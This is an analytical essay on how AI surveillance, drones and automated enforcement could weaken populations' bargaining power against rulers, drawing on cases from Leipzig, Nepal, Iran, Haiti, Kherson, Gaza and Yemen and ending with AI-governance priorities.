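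Even very good information about a population does not let a ruler remove all its bargaining power. A ruler still needs skilled people to work well, and arresting organisers helps little if people will protest without them. The Stasi had informers in many of East Germany's opposition groups, but in October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, far more than the police could arrest, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

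## Uprisings: when soldiers and police refuse orders

The marchers in Leipzig also got through because nobody fired on them. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city that evening, but their commanders let the march pass. When enforcers come from the same families and neighbourhoods as everyone else, the chance that they will refuse to shoot is part of the population's bargaining power. The argument's fourth premise is that machines can remove that chance. How much a ruler would gain depends on how often enforcers refuse, and on whether those who refuse are ordinary police or their commanders.

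### Counting campaigns and defections

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They judged each campaign's success by comparing its stated goals with what the government then did. They found that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but only 26 percent of violent ones.

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that unarmed campaigns do better partly because they cause more defections, in which soldiers, police or officials stop obeying and supporting the ruler. A soldier has more reason to worry about the consequences of shooting people if they are unarmed. He can also change sides more safely, because a movement that doesn't kill people is unlikely to kill him. In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth called these shifts in loyalty one of the most important factors in whether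 mass campaigns succeed, and said that large numbers of participants matter because they can provoke such shifts.

Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data behind this comparison left out some campaigns and that many of the campaigns it counted as nonviolent included riots. Chenoweth reported the same year that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with only 8 percent of violent ones.

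It is also hard to tell how much defections contribute to success, because soldiers and police often defect when a government is already failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 campaigns face a failing government and 50 face a solid one. Whatever the police do, campaigns succeed 80 percent of the time against failing governments and 20 percent against solid ones. Police defect in 40 of the campaigns against failing governments and 10 of those against solid ones. Campaigns with defections would then succeed 68 percent of the time and those without 32 percent, even though defections had no effect.

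### A soldier's choice

A simple model shows why defection and collapse are so hard to separate. A soldier who refuses to fire expects a punishment worth *F* if the ruler survives. If he fires and the ruler falls, he expects revenge or a trial worth *T*. Shooting also burdens his conscience by *c*. If *p* is the chance that the ruler falls, he refuses when

*p* > (*F* − *c*) / (*F* + *T*)

Suppose that *T* is 30, *c* is 15, and the punishment for refusing is 60, but commanders catch only half of those who refuse. The expected punishment, *F*, is then 30, and the soldier refuses once he thinks the ruler has more than a 25 percent chance of falling. If cameras record every refusal, *F* rises to 60, and he refuses only once he thinks that chance is above 50 percent. A ruler can therefore use discriminate coercion on his own police, and might make them more obedient without replacing any. Peace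 Science Digest lists public brutality against accused defectors among the ways authoritarian rulers keep their supporters loyal.

Each refusal makes the ruler more likely to fall, which gives other soldiers a reason to refuse. Katz (2026), in *Why mass protest alone has not toppled Iran’s rulers*, points to the Philippines in 1986, where defections spread within a few days of a key commander changing sides.

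Some soldiers expect revenge because of their unit or religion, whatever they do. Refusing orders doesn't protect them, so *T* no longer affects their choice and the threshold in the example rises to 75 percent. An opposition that wants soldiers to defect must assure them that they will be spared if they do, just as a ruler who threatens his subjects must assure them that they will be spared if they obey.

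### Refusal and obedience, 2011 to 2020

In Tunisia, the army did not defend President Ben Ali, who fled in January 2011 after police failed to stop the protests. Accounts differ on whether the army's commander ever received an order to fire, which a popular story says he refused. The army was small, and Ben Ali had favoured the police over it, so it had little to lose from his fall.

Egypt's generals announced that they would not use force against the people, and took power when President Mubarak resigned in February 2011. Two years later they removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, and security forces killed at least 800 of Morsi's supporters in Cairo in one day. This suggests that the army held back in 2011 more because of its own interests than because of its soldiers' consciences.

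Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which faced protests by its Shiite majority the same year, had long recruited its forces from Sunnis, including many foreigners. These forces obeyed orders, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent reinforcements. In Syria, tens of thousands of mostly Sunni soldiers deserted, but Assad relied on units led largely by officers from his own Alawite minority, many of whom feared revenge against all Alawites if he fell. In late 2024, poorly paid conscripts in the rest of his army abandoned their posts, and his government fell in less than two weeks.

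After Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in Belarus's presidential election of August 2020, hundreds of thousands of people protested. Police arrested almost 7,000 of them within days and beat many, but killed few. Some officers resigned, but no unit changed sides. Russia also promised to send police if Lukashenko needed them. Officers probably feel less guilt about arresting someone than about shooting into a crowd, so discriminate coercion may also reduce refusals by lowering *c*.

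### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's government fell the day after police fired on protesters on the first day of the uprising. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) reports that young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu on 8 September to protest against corruption and a ban on 26 social media platforms. Police shot into the crowd repeatedly over about three hours, killing 17 people, and two more died elsewhere. An official inquiry found that the firing lasted more than four hours and that nobody tried to stop it, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Karki Commission’s recommendations on the Gen Z protests explained in 10 points* (2026).

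The government lifted the ban that evening, but the killings brought out larger and angrier crowds. The next day people burned parliament and the Supreme Court, overran most of the city's police stations and beat three policemen to death. Police at parliament shot at protesters again. A man who was at the prime minister's residence told Human Rights Watch that police there promised the crowd not to shoot and then opened the gate. Seventy-seven people died over the two days, according to Asia News Network's *Former Nepali PM Oli denies ordering police to fire*.

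By then the commanders had stopped supporting the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli. Pokharel (2025) reports in *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister* that the army chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, and the heads of the other security agencies agreed that morning not to use force and to ask Oli to resign. He resisted until the police and intelligence chiefs warned him that delay would make things worse. Sigdel gave the inquiry a different account. According to Republica's *Army Chief proposed two options to PM Oli during Gen-Z protests*, he said he had offered Oli a choice between a political solution, including resignation if necessary, and a lawful cabinet request to deploy the army. Setopati reports that Oli's side says deployment was necessary but not possible. It is therefore unclear whether the army refused to save him or never received a valid order. The inquiry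 may not settle this, because it did not investigate the second day's violence, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026).

Oli could not easily check whether the situation was as hopeless as his security chiefs told him. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes the general problem. Some agents know better than their superiors which protests they can't control, and this knowledge makes them more useful but also gives them an opportunity to defy orders.

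The protesters got a new government within four days, but they got it through the army. Sigdel invited them to his headquarters, where they chose a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as their candidate for prime minister. Nepal also fits poorly with the theory that protesters' violence keeps enforcers loyal, since police gave way to crowds that were burning buildings and killing officers.

### Iran, January 2026

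In Iran, the security forces obeyed their orders. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet and telephones. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered a crackdown "without any restraint". Witnesses saw security forces fire into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns, though a police commander said his men had used no firearms against protesters.

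The government reported 3,117 deaths. By 15 February the Iranian rights group HRANA had confirmed 7,015, including 6,508 protesters and 214 members of the security forces, and was reviewing 11,744 more. The shutdown makes an exact count impossible, but even the official figure is very high for a few weeks of protest.

Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei depended most on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which is separate from the regular army, and on its volunteer militia, the Basij. Iranian officials said he thought the risk of defections from the IRGC was "almost non-existent", according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026). According to Ynet's *Cracks behind the uniforms*, the regular army guarded important sites, which freed the IRGC to confront protesters. The soldiers most likely to refuse orders therefore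 rarely had to decide whether to shoot.

The IRGC also had much to lose. It controls large businesses, and Katz thinks its commanders had less reason than regular officers to expect their institution to survive a revolution. Its intelligence branch still threatened to put disobedient personnel on trial, though it soon deleted that passage. The Long War Journal, published by FDD, a think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says the government also brought in more than 800 fighters from Lebanon and Iraq.

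Some enforcers probably refused orders. One IRGC member told The Media Line through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for work on 8 January. Israeli television, citing unnamed Western intelligence sources, reported hundreds of defections by junior and mid-level officers, but this is weak evidence from a country hostile to Iran. Nakhoul (2026), in *Why Iran’s clerical regime still holds as protests rage*, found no signs of a split in the security elite.

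The forces kept obeying after Khamenei's death in February. By October, the government was hunting protesters individually. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes televised confessions, executions and threats against the families of critics living abroad, and reports that many Iranians were too frightened to protest. The government had first stopped the protests in January with mass shooting, which required a great many men willing to kill but did not require precise force.

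### Enforcers strong enough to threaten the ruler

The soldiers a ruler relies on to stop uprisings are expensive to keep loyal, and they can turn on him. *Contracting on Violence*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, explains that when only the army can defeat a mass uprising, it can use the dictator's dependence to demand money, independence and a say in policy. It can also remove him, as Egypt's army did.

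*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models security agencies that prevent opponents from organising. In the model, an agency can enrich itself at the expense of this work in two ways. It can use political influence to take part of what the ruler gains from power, or it can profit from corruption that costs the ruler nothing directly, such as extorting shopkeepers.

In one model of a ruler and his security agency, the ruler is more likely to survive, and both are better off, when the agency can gain only through politics and not through corruption. An agency that lives off the ruler's income loses that income if he falls, so it has good reason to find plotters. Opportunities for corruption distort this incentive, since a secret police chief who makes his money from smugglers may pay less attention to dissidents. Replacing such agents with machines could spare a ruler both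 the need to motivate them and the risk that corruption will distract them.

### Roff's argument

In a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, Heather Roff considered how authoritarian rulers might use autonomous weapons at home. Most of the debate about these weapons concerned war between states. She expected the weapons to spread widely. Governments that couldn't build them would buy them, openly or on the black market, and some would want them mainly for use against their own people.

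Roff starts from the theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which leaders survive by rewarding their winning coalition. Police and soldiers receive some of these rewards because the ruler needs them to coerce anyone. Roff imagines autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity. Such weapons need no wages or status and will never turn against a policy, so a ruler who has them can stop rewarding his enforcers. He can then frighten the other members of his coalition into supporting him instead of rewarding them, which shrinks the coalition he has to satisfy.

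Roff considers the objection that rulers will always need bureaucracies, whose members will always want something in return. She accepts that this has been true so far, but points out that every past system of terror relied on people, who are corruptible, jealous and fickle. Another objection is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Roff replies that they may or may not, depending on the regime's technology and on whether it has foreign aid or free resources such as oil. She adds that even a few successful regimes would encourage other rulers to copy them.

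One reader replied that rulers could benefit long before machines replaced everyone. Riot-control robots might need many human supervisors, but fewer than the police they replaced. These operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists could control them and digital records would show who had disobeyed. Robots would also need less protection than police officers, so they could use less lethal force and create fewer martyrs.

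Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 operators in five buildings replace 10,000 riot police, and that 40 armed guards watch each building. The ruler now depends mainly on the loyalty of 200 guards, whom he can afford to pay very well. But each guard is more dangerous to him than each riot officer was. If the 40 guards at one building mutiny, he loses a fifth of his force, whereas a mutiny by 40 of the original police would have taken away only 0.4 percent.

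### Can a ruler rely on the machines?

Robots still need mechanics, spare parts, electricity and software updates, and the people who provide these could refuse. They would probably have less influence over an uprising than police do, because a drone can keep flying for some time after its mechanic goes on strike, while police who let a crowd through can bring down a government within hours. Oli fell in two days, and a ruler with working machines might only need them to last that long. Mechanics would have more leverage in a long campaign of repression, though the ruler could hire foreigners to replace them.

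Relying on foreign suppliers creates another weakness, because a company or government abroad might stop sending parts or keep a way to disable the machines. Lukashenko accepted a similar dependence on Russia, and Bahrain's monarchy on Saudi Arabia. A ruler in this position depends less on his subjects and more on his patron, who may not care how he treats them.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure because enemies can hack it from a distance, nobody can punish or imprison it, and any loyalty it shows is only simulated. Hacking is a real danger. Belarusian opponents of Lukashenko broke into police databases in 2021, and a successful attack on identical robots could disable thousands at once, whereas protesters usually have to win over police officers in much smaller groups. The points about punishment and loyalty are weaker.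 A ruler threatens soldiers because they might disobey, and he would not need to threaten a machine that reliably followed orders. But if an autonomous system stopped following orders, the threats that work on soldiers would be useless against it.

Someone also has to command the machines. In Egypt and Nepal, generals and security chiefs made the decisive choices, rather than ordinary soldiers. Robots under Sigdel's command would not have saved Oli if Sigdel wanted him to resign. Oli would have needed to control them himself, and then whoever held the passwords could have threatened him. This is why some proposals would limit who can command automated forces.

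Automation would therefore leave rulers exposed to coups, but their subjects might gain less from those coups. Nepal's army chief had reason to bargain with protesters, because the alternative was to send soldiers with automatic weapons against crowds of young Nepalis. A commander with obedient machines could remove a prime minister without having to bargain with protesters.

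## Prices and field reports: cheap drones and automated targeting of civilians

Rulers can already buy machines that do parts of the work of coercion, such as following a person around a city or carrying a bomb to a house, but they cannot yet buy a robot police force that would hold a capital against a crowd. The argument's first premise is that such machines have made discriminate coercion cheaper by cutting whichever cost used to limit it. Prices show how far some of these costs have fallen, and reports from Haiti, Ukraine, Gaza and Yemen show how governments have taken advantage of the drop.

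### What it costs to follow someone

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to follow one suspect around the clock by GPS and by other methods.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
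|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Most of the cost is wages, about $50 an hour for each agent. A beeper saves only about 60 percent because two agents still have to follow it. A GPS device needs agents only to install and remove it, so 28 days of tracking costs $240, compared with $184,800 with five cars. Bankston and Soltani argue that high costs once protected privacy, because police would pay for weeks of surveillance only in unusually important cases. They propose that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

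Their figures leave out equipment and the time agents spend reading the results, which can cost more than the tracking. An agent who spent 15 minutes a day on one suspect's movements would cost $350 over 28 days, while the cheapest phone company charged $30 for the data. The estimates also cover only suspects whom the police have already chosen. A ruler who wants to know which of a million people is organising a strike has to search everyone's records, and until recently that took a great many people to read them.

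AI models can now do much of this reading. In mid-2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens (the units into which a model divides its input) for video sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. An hour of video came to about a million tokens, so analysing it cost about 11 cents. A guard who earned $15 an hour and watched ten screens would cost $1.50 an hour per screen. Using the model to analyse one camera's footage day and night would cost about $80 a month, and a million cameras would cost close to $1 billion a year. A government would therefore probably use simpler software for most footage and keep general models for the parts that matter. These figures exclude the cameras, the storage, and the police who respond to what the software finds.

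These prices also leave out the cost of mistakes. Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates, scans 20 billion vehicles a month and sends alerts to police within seconds, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. If one scan in a million produced a false alert, police would receive 20,000 false alerts a month. *Surveillance Technologies* describes a man who was arrested after a faulty alert and reached a $35,000 settlement with the officer. That is far more than a month of tracking would cost by any of these methods except teams of agents and cars. A ruler who doesn't have to compensate people for wrongful arrests can use the same software for less than an American police department can.

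### What it costs to reach someone

The drones the CIA flew over Pakistan were expensive. The US Air Force priced a set of four Reapers, with their control station and satellite link, at $56.5 million in 2011 dollars. Each Hellfire missile they fired cost roughly $100,000 or more. In Ukraine, a small attack drone that a pilot steers into its target cost around $500 in 2024.

A small drone can replace the missile at less than a hundredth of the price, but it can't replace the Reaper. A Reaper could fly from a base hundreds of kilometres away and watch a valley for most of a day. A small drone typically flies for less than half an hour, and someone has to launch it from fairly close to the target.

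The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets. At $500 per drone, an army spends $1,250 to $2,500 for every one that arrives, and more for every one that does what its pilot intended. Skilled pilots are also scarce, which limits how many drones an army can use at once, as Smith points out in *The future of war is the future of society*.

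Haiti's spending gives a better idea of the full price because its government has paid for a whole campaign. In March 2025 it began a one-year, $52 million contract with a company reportedly linked to Erik Prince, founder of the American security firm Blackwater, according to canada-haiti.ca's *Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’*. Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations, which killed at least 1,243 people, by 21 January 2026. Spreading the contract's cost evenly over the year gives about $330,000 per operation and about $37,000 per death.

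These averages are rough, because the contract also paid for other help to the police, and the government paid for the Haitian officers who took part. Even so, ten $500 drones would make up less than 2 percent of the cost of an average operation. Most of the money presumably pays for people, including those who find the targets, so even free drones would not make such a campaign much cheaper.

It was still cheap compared with the UN-backed police mission in Haiti, which needed an estimated $800 million a year, according to Fortune (2025), and had only 991 of its planned 2,500 personnel. Prince's current company, Vectus Global, sent nearly 200 people. The government got a force that could kill inside gang territory for about a fifteenth of what the police mission needed, though the mission was also supposed to help the police secure the streets.

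### Haiti: reaching districts without holding them

Gangs controlled around 90 percent of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, in 2025, and the police could not safely enter much of it. The prime minister set up a task force of contractors and Haitian police that attacks gangs with explosive drones and operates outside the normal oversight of the national police. Its drone attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

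Nearly 200 foreigners are few enough for a weak government to hire, and they don't live among the people they attack. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), an Italian report from Port-au-Prince, describes them as spending most of their time in a closed hotel in the city centre. Bahrain's monarchy solved the problem of disobedient police by recruiting thousands of foreigners, but a ruler with drones may need only a few hundred.

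The campaign looks selective in the reported figures. Of the 1,243 people killed, at least 60 were reportedly not gang members, 17 of them children, according to Human Rights Watch figures quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, residents with no link to gangs made up 5 percent of the people killed or injured by drones and helicopters, compared with 19 percent in ground operations. These shares come from casualty figures in the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) by BINUH, the UN office in the country.

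The true share of bystanders may be higher. Human Rights Watch (2026) relied on attacks reported by organisations working in Haiti, and it's hard to establish who was a gang member in places where outsiders can't go. Some members are children whom gangs forced to join. The average operation killed almost nine people and the deadliest killed 57, so the task force can hardly have established the guilt of each person. In September 2025 it attacked a party attended by gang members in the district of Simon Pelé and killed children playing in the street outside. Counts of the children killed range from three to eight. By the end of the year, BINUH had heard of no official investigation into any death or injury from the security operations.

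The drones forced gang leaders to keep moving, and their men attacked less often in daylight. But by March 2026 the campaign had not killed or captured any major leader, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group quoted in Small Wars Journal. Leaders dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. AFP's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown* (2026) reports that UN sanctions experts found the strikes had helped slow the gangs' advance in the capital while pushing them into other areas. Gangs also paid for the funerals and medical care of civilians killed or injured in the strikes, which strengthened their hold on these neighbourhoods.

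Residents could not make themselves safe by obeying the government. In Croix-des-Bouquets, near the capital, gangs killed 24 people in three months because they suspected the victims of helping the police or because the victims had videos of police operations on their phones. BINUH attributes the otherwise low level of violence there to the gangs' total control. This seems to fit Kalyvas's account, because the government can now reach people in enemy territory but still can't protect anyone who helps it.

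The drones may have achieved more when police followed them. By December 2026 the gangs had left some central districts of the capital, and the police had taken a hilltop post near Kenscoff overlooking one of the approaches to the city. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years credited the drones with that success, but told Il Post that the police and soldiers were too weak to hold the districts they had retaken. Violence had also moved. Between April and June 2026, fighting between rival gangs in and around the capital killed 463 people and drove more than 18,000 from their homes, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026).

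A government can't tax a district it can't hold, so killing gang members there does little by itself to make the residents more valuable to it. Haiti's rulers may be looking for money elsewhere. Ackerson reports in *Haiti's Vectus Gamble* that Prince said his company would also design and run a customs programme once security improved. Customs officers need to control only ports and border crossings. A government funded mainly by customs duties would still need people to be able to buy imports, but it would have less need to win over any particular neighbourhood.

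### Kherson: choosing people because they are there

Kherson, in southern Ukraine, lies on the right bank of the Dnipro, within range of small drones that Russian units fly from the left bank. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), these units have attacked civilians along more than 300 kilometres of the river. Local authorities have counted over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. The commission interviewed 226 people and established where 247 videos were filmed. It found that operators chased people on foot and in vehicles, and attacked ambulances and fire crews. One woman stopped hanging out her laundry because it would show that somebody lived there.

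The drones carried live cameras, so the operators could see whom they were attacking, but this did not prevent the attacks. People close to these units posted the videos online with mocking captions.

The same channels told residents to leave, and thousands did. The commission concluded that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out and amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. Russia did not answer the commission's requests for information. The commission could not reach a conclusion on Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, partly because it had no access to those areas.

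Under Kalyvas's definition, this is indiscriminate violence, even though each drone could hit one chosen person. The operators targeted people for being in the area, and people could comply only by leaving. This suited Russia, which gained nothing from the work or taxes of people on the Ukrainian side. Cheap drones made the policy affordable. One injured a woman as she was parking her car, a target on which an army would rarely spend a $100,000 missile.

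Russia used police methods instead in the part of the Zaporizhzhia region it occupied. In 2022 and 2023, its officials accused certain residents of acting against Russia, detained them and forced them to walk 10 to 15 kilometres through dangerous ground to Ukrainian-held territory. This was brutal but discriminate coercion, and it needed no drones because Russia already controlled the area. A ruler who expels selected opponents can keep everyone else as workers and taxpayers.

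### Gaza: a cheap list and expensive bombs

Israel used software in Gaza to select potential targets faster than its analysts could. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. For a time, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target separately.

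If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Analysts using older methods might have needed hours or days for each name. Most of the time saved comes from the decision to check so little, since the software could have produced a list for analysts to investigate properly.

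The officers also said that the army often bombed marked men at home, where they were easier to find, and that commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant. The army reportedly used unguided bombs on many of these men because it did not want to waste expensive guided ones. Identifying a person now took so little work that the list included thousands of people whom the army did not consider worth a precise weapon. The men's families and neighbours could die regardless of what they had done, so the strikes gave them little reason to obey.

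Here one cost fell while another stayed high. Cheaper precise weapons might have spared some of the neighbours, but they might also have encouraged the army to lengthen the list. The small drones in Kherson were both cheap and precise, and their operators used them to attack anyone they found.

### Yemen: does precision or politics produce restraint?

Precise weapons can also make it cheaper to punish a whole population. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids in Yemen between 2015 and 2022, in a war against the Houthis, an armed movement that had seized the capital. Bales and Mutschler report in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that over a third of the raids hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats and waterworks. Another 39 percent hit targets that nobody could identify.

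Bales and Mutschler consider this a strategy, because such attacks took place only in areas the Houthis controlled. Destroying wells and fishing boats would force people to leave and deprive the Houthis of recruits. They think precision made the strategy worthwhile, since bombing a whole district with unguided bombs to destroy a few wells would have been wasteful. By killing people and destroying livelihoods, the coalition reduced what the population could produce for any ruler, including the government it was trying to restore.

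Bales and Mutschler conclude that political institutions, rather than precise weapons, restrain governments from killing civilians. Leaders who answer to elections, courts and a free press face consequences for killing civilians, while autocrats can hide the deaths or justify them. They note that attacks on Yemeni civilians declined after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 brought international scrutiny, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened. The same two air forces hit a narrower range of military targets in Syria, where they flew under American command and targeting rules.

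Neither comparison is decisive. Two months after Khashoggi's murder, the two sides in Yemen agreed to a ceasefire around the port of Hodeidah, and that alone may have reduced the bombing. In Syria, the Gulf states were minor partners in a war against the Islamic State and may not have wanted to empty the areas it held. But the comparisons count strongly against the idea that better aim is enough, because the air forces had precise weapons throughout.

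Israel is a difficult case for this argument, since it has elections, courts and a critical press. Bales and Mutschler answer that its checks on executive power had weakened, and note that V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. V-Dem based that decision largely on the government's attempt in 2023 to limit the power of the courts, which began before the war, so their answer does not depend mainly on how Israel fought the war. A stronger objection is that the United States bombed South Vietnamese hamlets for years despite having independent courts and a free press.

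The people in those hamlets could not vote in American elections or easily sue in American courts. Institutions that restrain a government mainly protect the people who can use them, so they should protect people better at home than abroad. When Haiti's government began the drone strikes, the country had had no elected national officials since January 2023, so residents of Port-au-Prince had few ways to punish the government for the deaths of their children. If Bales and Mutschler are right, the same drones would be less dangerous to subjects who could vote the government out. If a government no longer needs to respect its subjects' votes, they would have to rely on pressure from abroad, as Yemenis did.

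### The same drones in the hands of rebels

In these four cases, governments used technology against people who could do little in return. Under Orwell's rule, we would expect the opposite, since ordinary people can afford a $500 weapon. Rebels in several countries have used cheap drones with considerable success.

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups, which had no aircraft, armed civilian drones. For a time they used small drones better than the army did. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies began an offensive, and drones helped it overrun many military outposts. In August 2024 the alliance captured Lashio, a city of well over 100,000 people and the site of the first regional command headquarters the army had ever lost.

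The advantage didn't last. The army bought large numbers of drones and jamming equipment, and used them alongside its air force. China wanted stability on its border and pressed the rebels to stop. It also makes most of the world's small drones and their parts, and its export controls made drones harder for the rebels to get. In April 2025 the rebels handed Lashio back to the army.

When Syria's rebels attacked Aleppo in November 2024, their drone unit struck commanders and armoured vehicles behind the front, which earlier rebel offensives had rarely managed. Assad's conscripts were already poorly paid and unwilling to fight, so the drones probably hastened a collapse that had other causes. The drones may also have led soldiers to give up sooner by persuading them that the government could no longer protect them.

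The Houthis gained the most. With Iranian help, they built drones and missiles that could reach Saudi oil facilities and Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi-led coalition agreed to a truce in April 2022. When the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, American warships sometimes used missiles costing about $2 million each to shoot down drones that cost a small fraction of that. The United States bombed the Houthis for seven weeks in 2025 and stopped after they agreed not to attack American ships.

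But the Houthis also rule most of Yemen's population, collecting taxes and imprisoning critics. Their drones gave them bargaining power over foreign governments but did not give the farmers they tax any power over the Houthis. Haiti's gangs likewise use their weapons to extort shopkeepers and drivers. A weapon that strengthens an armed group against the state strengthens the population only if the group needs the population's support, as Myanmar's resistance did when it relied on donations and volunteers.

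The essay in The New Atlantis extends the argument to small groups of determined people with no territory, and predicts that they will be able to attack power stations and airports far from where they live. Its main examples are Ukraine's attack on bombers deep inside Russia and Israel's attack on Iran's air defences, both in June 2025. These operations used small drones, but states with large intelligence services planned them, so they are weak evidence about what such groups could do.

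The essay also predicts that strong states would react by scanning communications and keeping a file on everyone in the country, to stop attacks before they happened. Peaceful opponents might then lose the most from rebels' drones, because a government that builds such a system to catch bombers can also use it to find the organisers of a labour strike.

### What decides which side gains

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rebels spend $100,000 on 200 drones and threaten a country's 1,000 electrical substations. Protecting each substation costs $50,000, so the government would have to spend $50 million, or 500 times as much as the rebels. It might prefer to pay them off, as Nigeria did with the militants who attacked its pipelines. But if the police can spend $1 million to find the dozen people who fly the drones, the government will do that instead, so the cost of finding the pilots matters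 much more in this example than the price of the drones.

Rebels have an information advantage when they attack fixed targets, because everyone knows where the police station is, but the police have to find out who attacked it. This advantage is much smaller where the government has phone records, cameras and control of the streets. Cheap drones should therefore help rebels most in countries like Myanmar or Yemen, where mountains and armed groups already kept the state out, and least in a city full of cameras.

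The number of drones each side can make matters more in a long war. In Smith's view, victory may go to whichever economy can produce more drones, and China has mastered every part of the supply chain. A reader of his essay replied that Ukraine was making about 4 million drones a year, with fewer and fewer Chinese parts. Both points favour organised states over rebels. A group that has to fight for years against a government with factories will need a foreign state to supply it, as Iran supplies the Houthis, and will then owe that state something.

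Jamming can make a stock of drones useless by cutting the radio link between pilot and aircraft, and governments can usually afford more jammers than rebels can. Drones that steer themselves to a target would remove much of this advantage, but a government that used them would also no longer need pilots willing to attack its own citizens.

Suppliers can also decide who gets to use drones. China's export controls weakened the resistance in Myanmar, and the US State Department gave Vectus Global the licence it needed to work in Haiti. A low price does not guarantee that a weapon will spread quickly to everyone who might want it. Haiti's gangs have plenty of money and guns, and prosecutors have investigated an alleged attempt to acquire drones through the Dominican Republic. Yet almost a year after the government began attacking the gangs with drones, Human Rights Watch found no evidence that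 the gangs were making significant use of drones themselves.

Most subjects who want something from a ruler are not rebels and have little use for a drone. For workers organising a strike, it matters more that a phone company sells a month of someone's location data for $30 than what any weapon costs.

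## What the analysis implies for priorities in AI governance

A law that stopped police from buying phone records might protect strike organisers better than a ban on any weapon. But governments, AI companies and charities have limited time and money to spend on the dangers of AI, and many of them worry more that AI will help somebody make a weapon that kills millions. Even if all six premises of the argument are true, they don't establish which danger should come first.

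### From a changed bargain to a priority

Precise force could be a smaller danger than weapons of mass destruction even if it changes the bargain between rulers and subjects more. An event's effect on that bargain doesn't measure the harm it does. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, but it left many surviving workers better able to bargain.

Anyone who argues that the control of populations deserves priority must also show that AI is likely to tighten it, that this would do lasting harm to many people, that too few people are working on the problem, and that more work would help. Only the harm that AI adds should count. V-Dem estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, and most of those governments had come to power without help from AI.

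*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines likelihood, scale and permanence in a single threshold. It defines a grand challenge as a development where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent of the gap between painless human extinction and the best civilisation people could build. Suppose a technology might let a totalitarian regime seize 1 percent of all resources for ever and waste them. If value is proportional to resources, the technology meets the threshold when the chance of this is at least one in ten. The paper lists both bioweapons and a takeover by whoever controls the most powerful AI as grand challenges, so the threshold can identify serious dangers but doesn't rank them.

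### A pandemic or a police state

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely humans were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, which AI had already done on one test. Control of populations is harder to forecast because it comes in degrees. Milder forms already exist, such as the facial recognition that seems to reduce protest in China, but no ruler can yet do without human enforcers.

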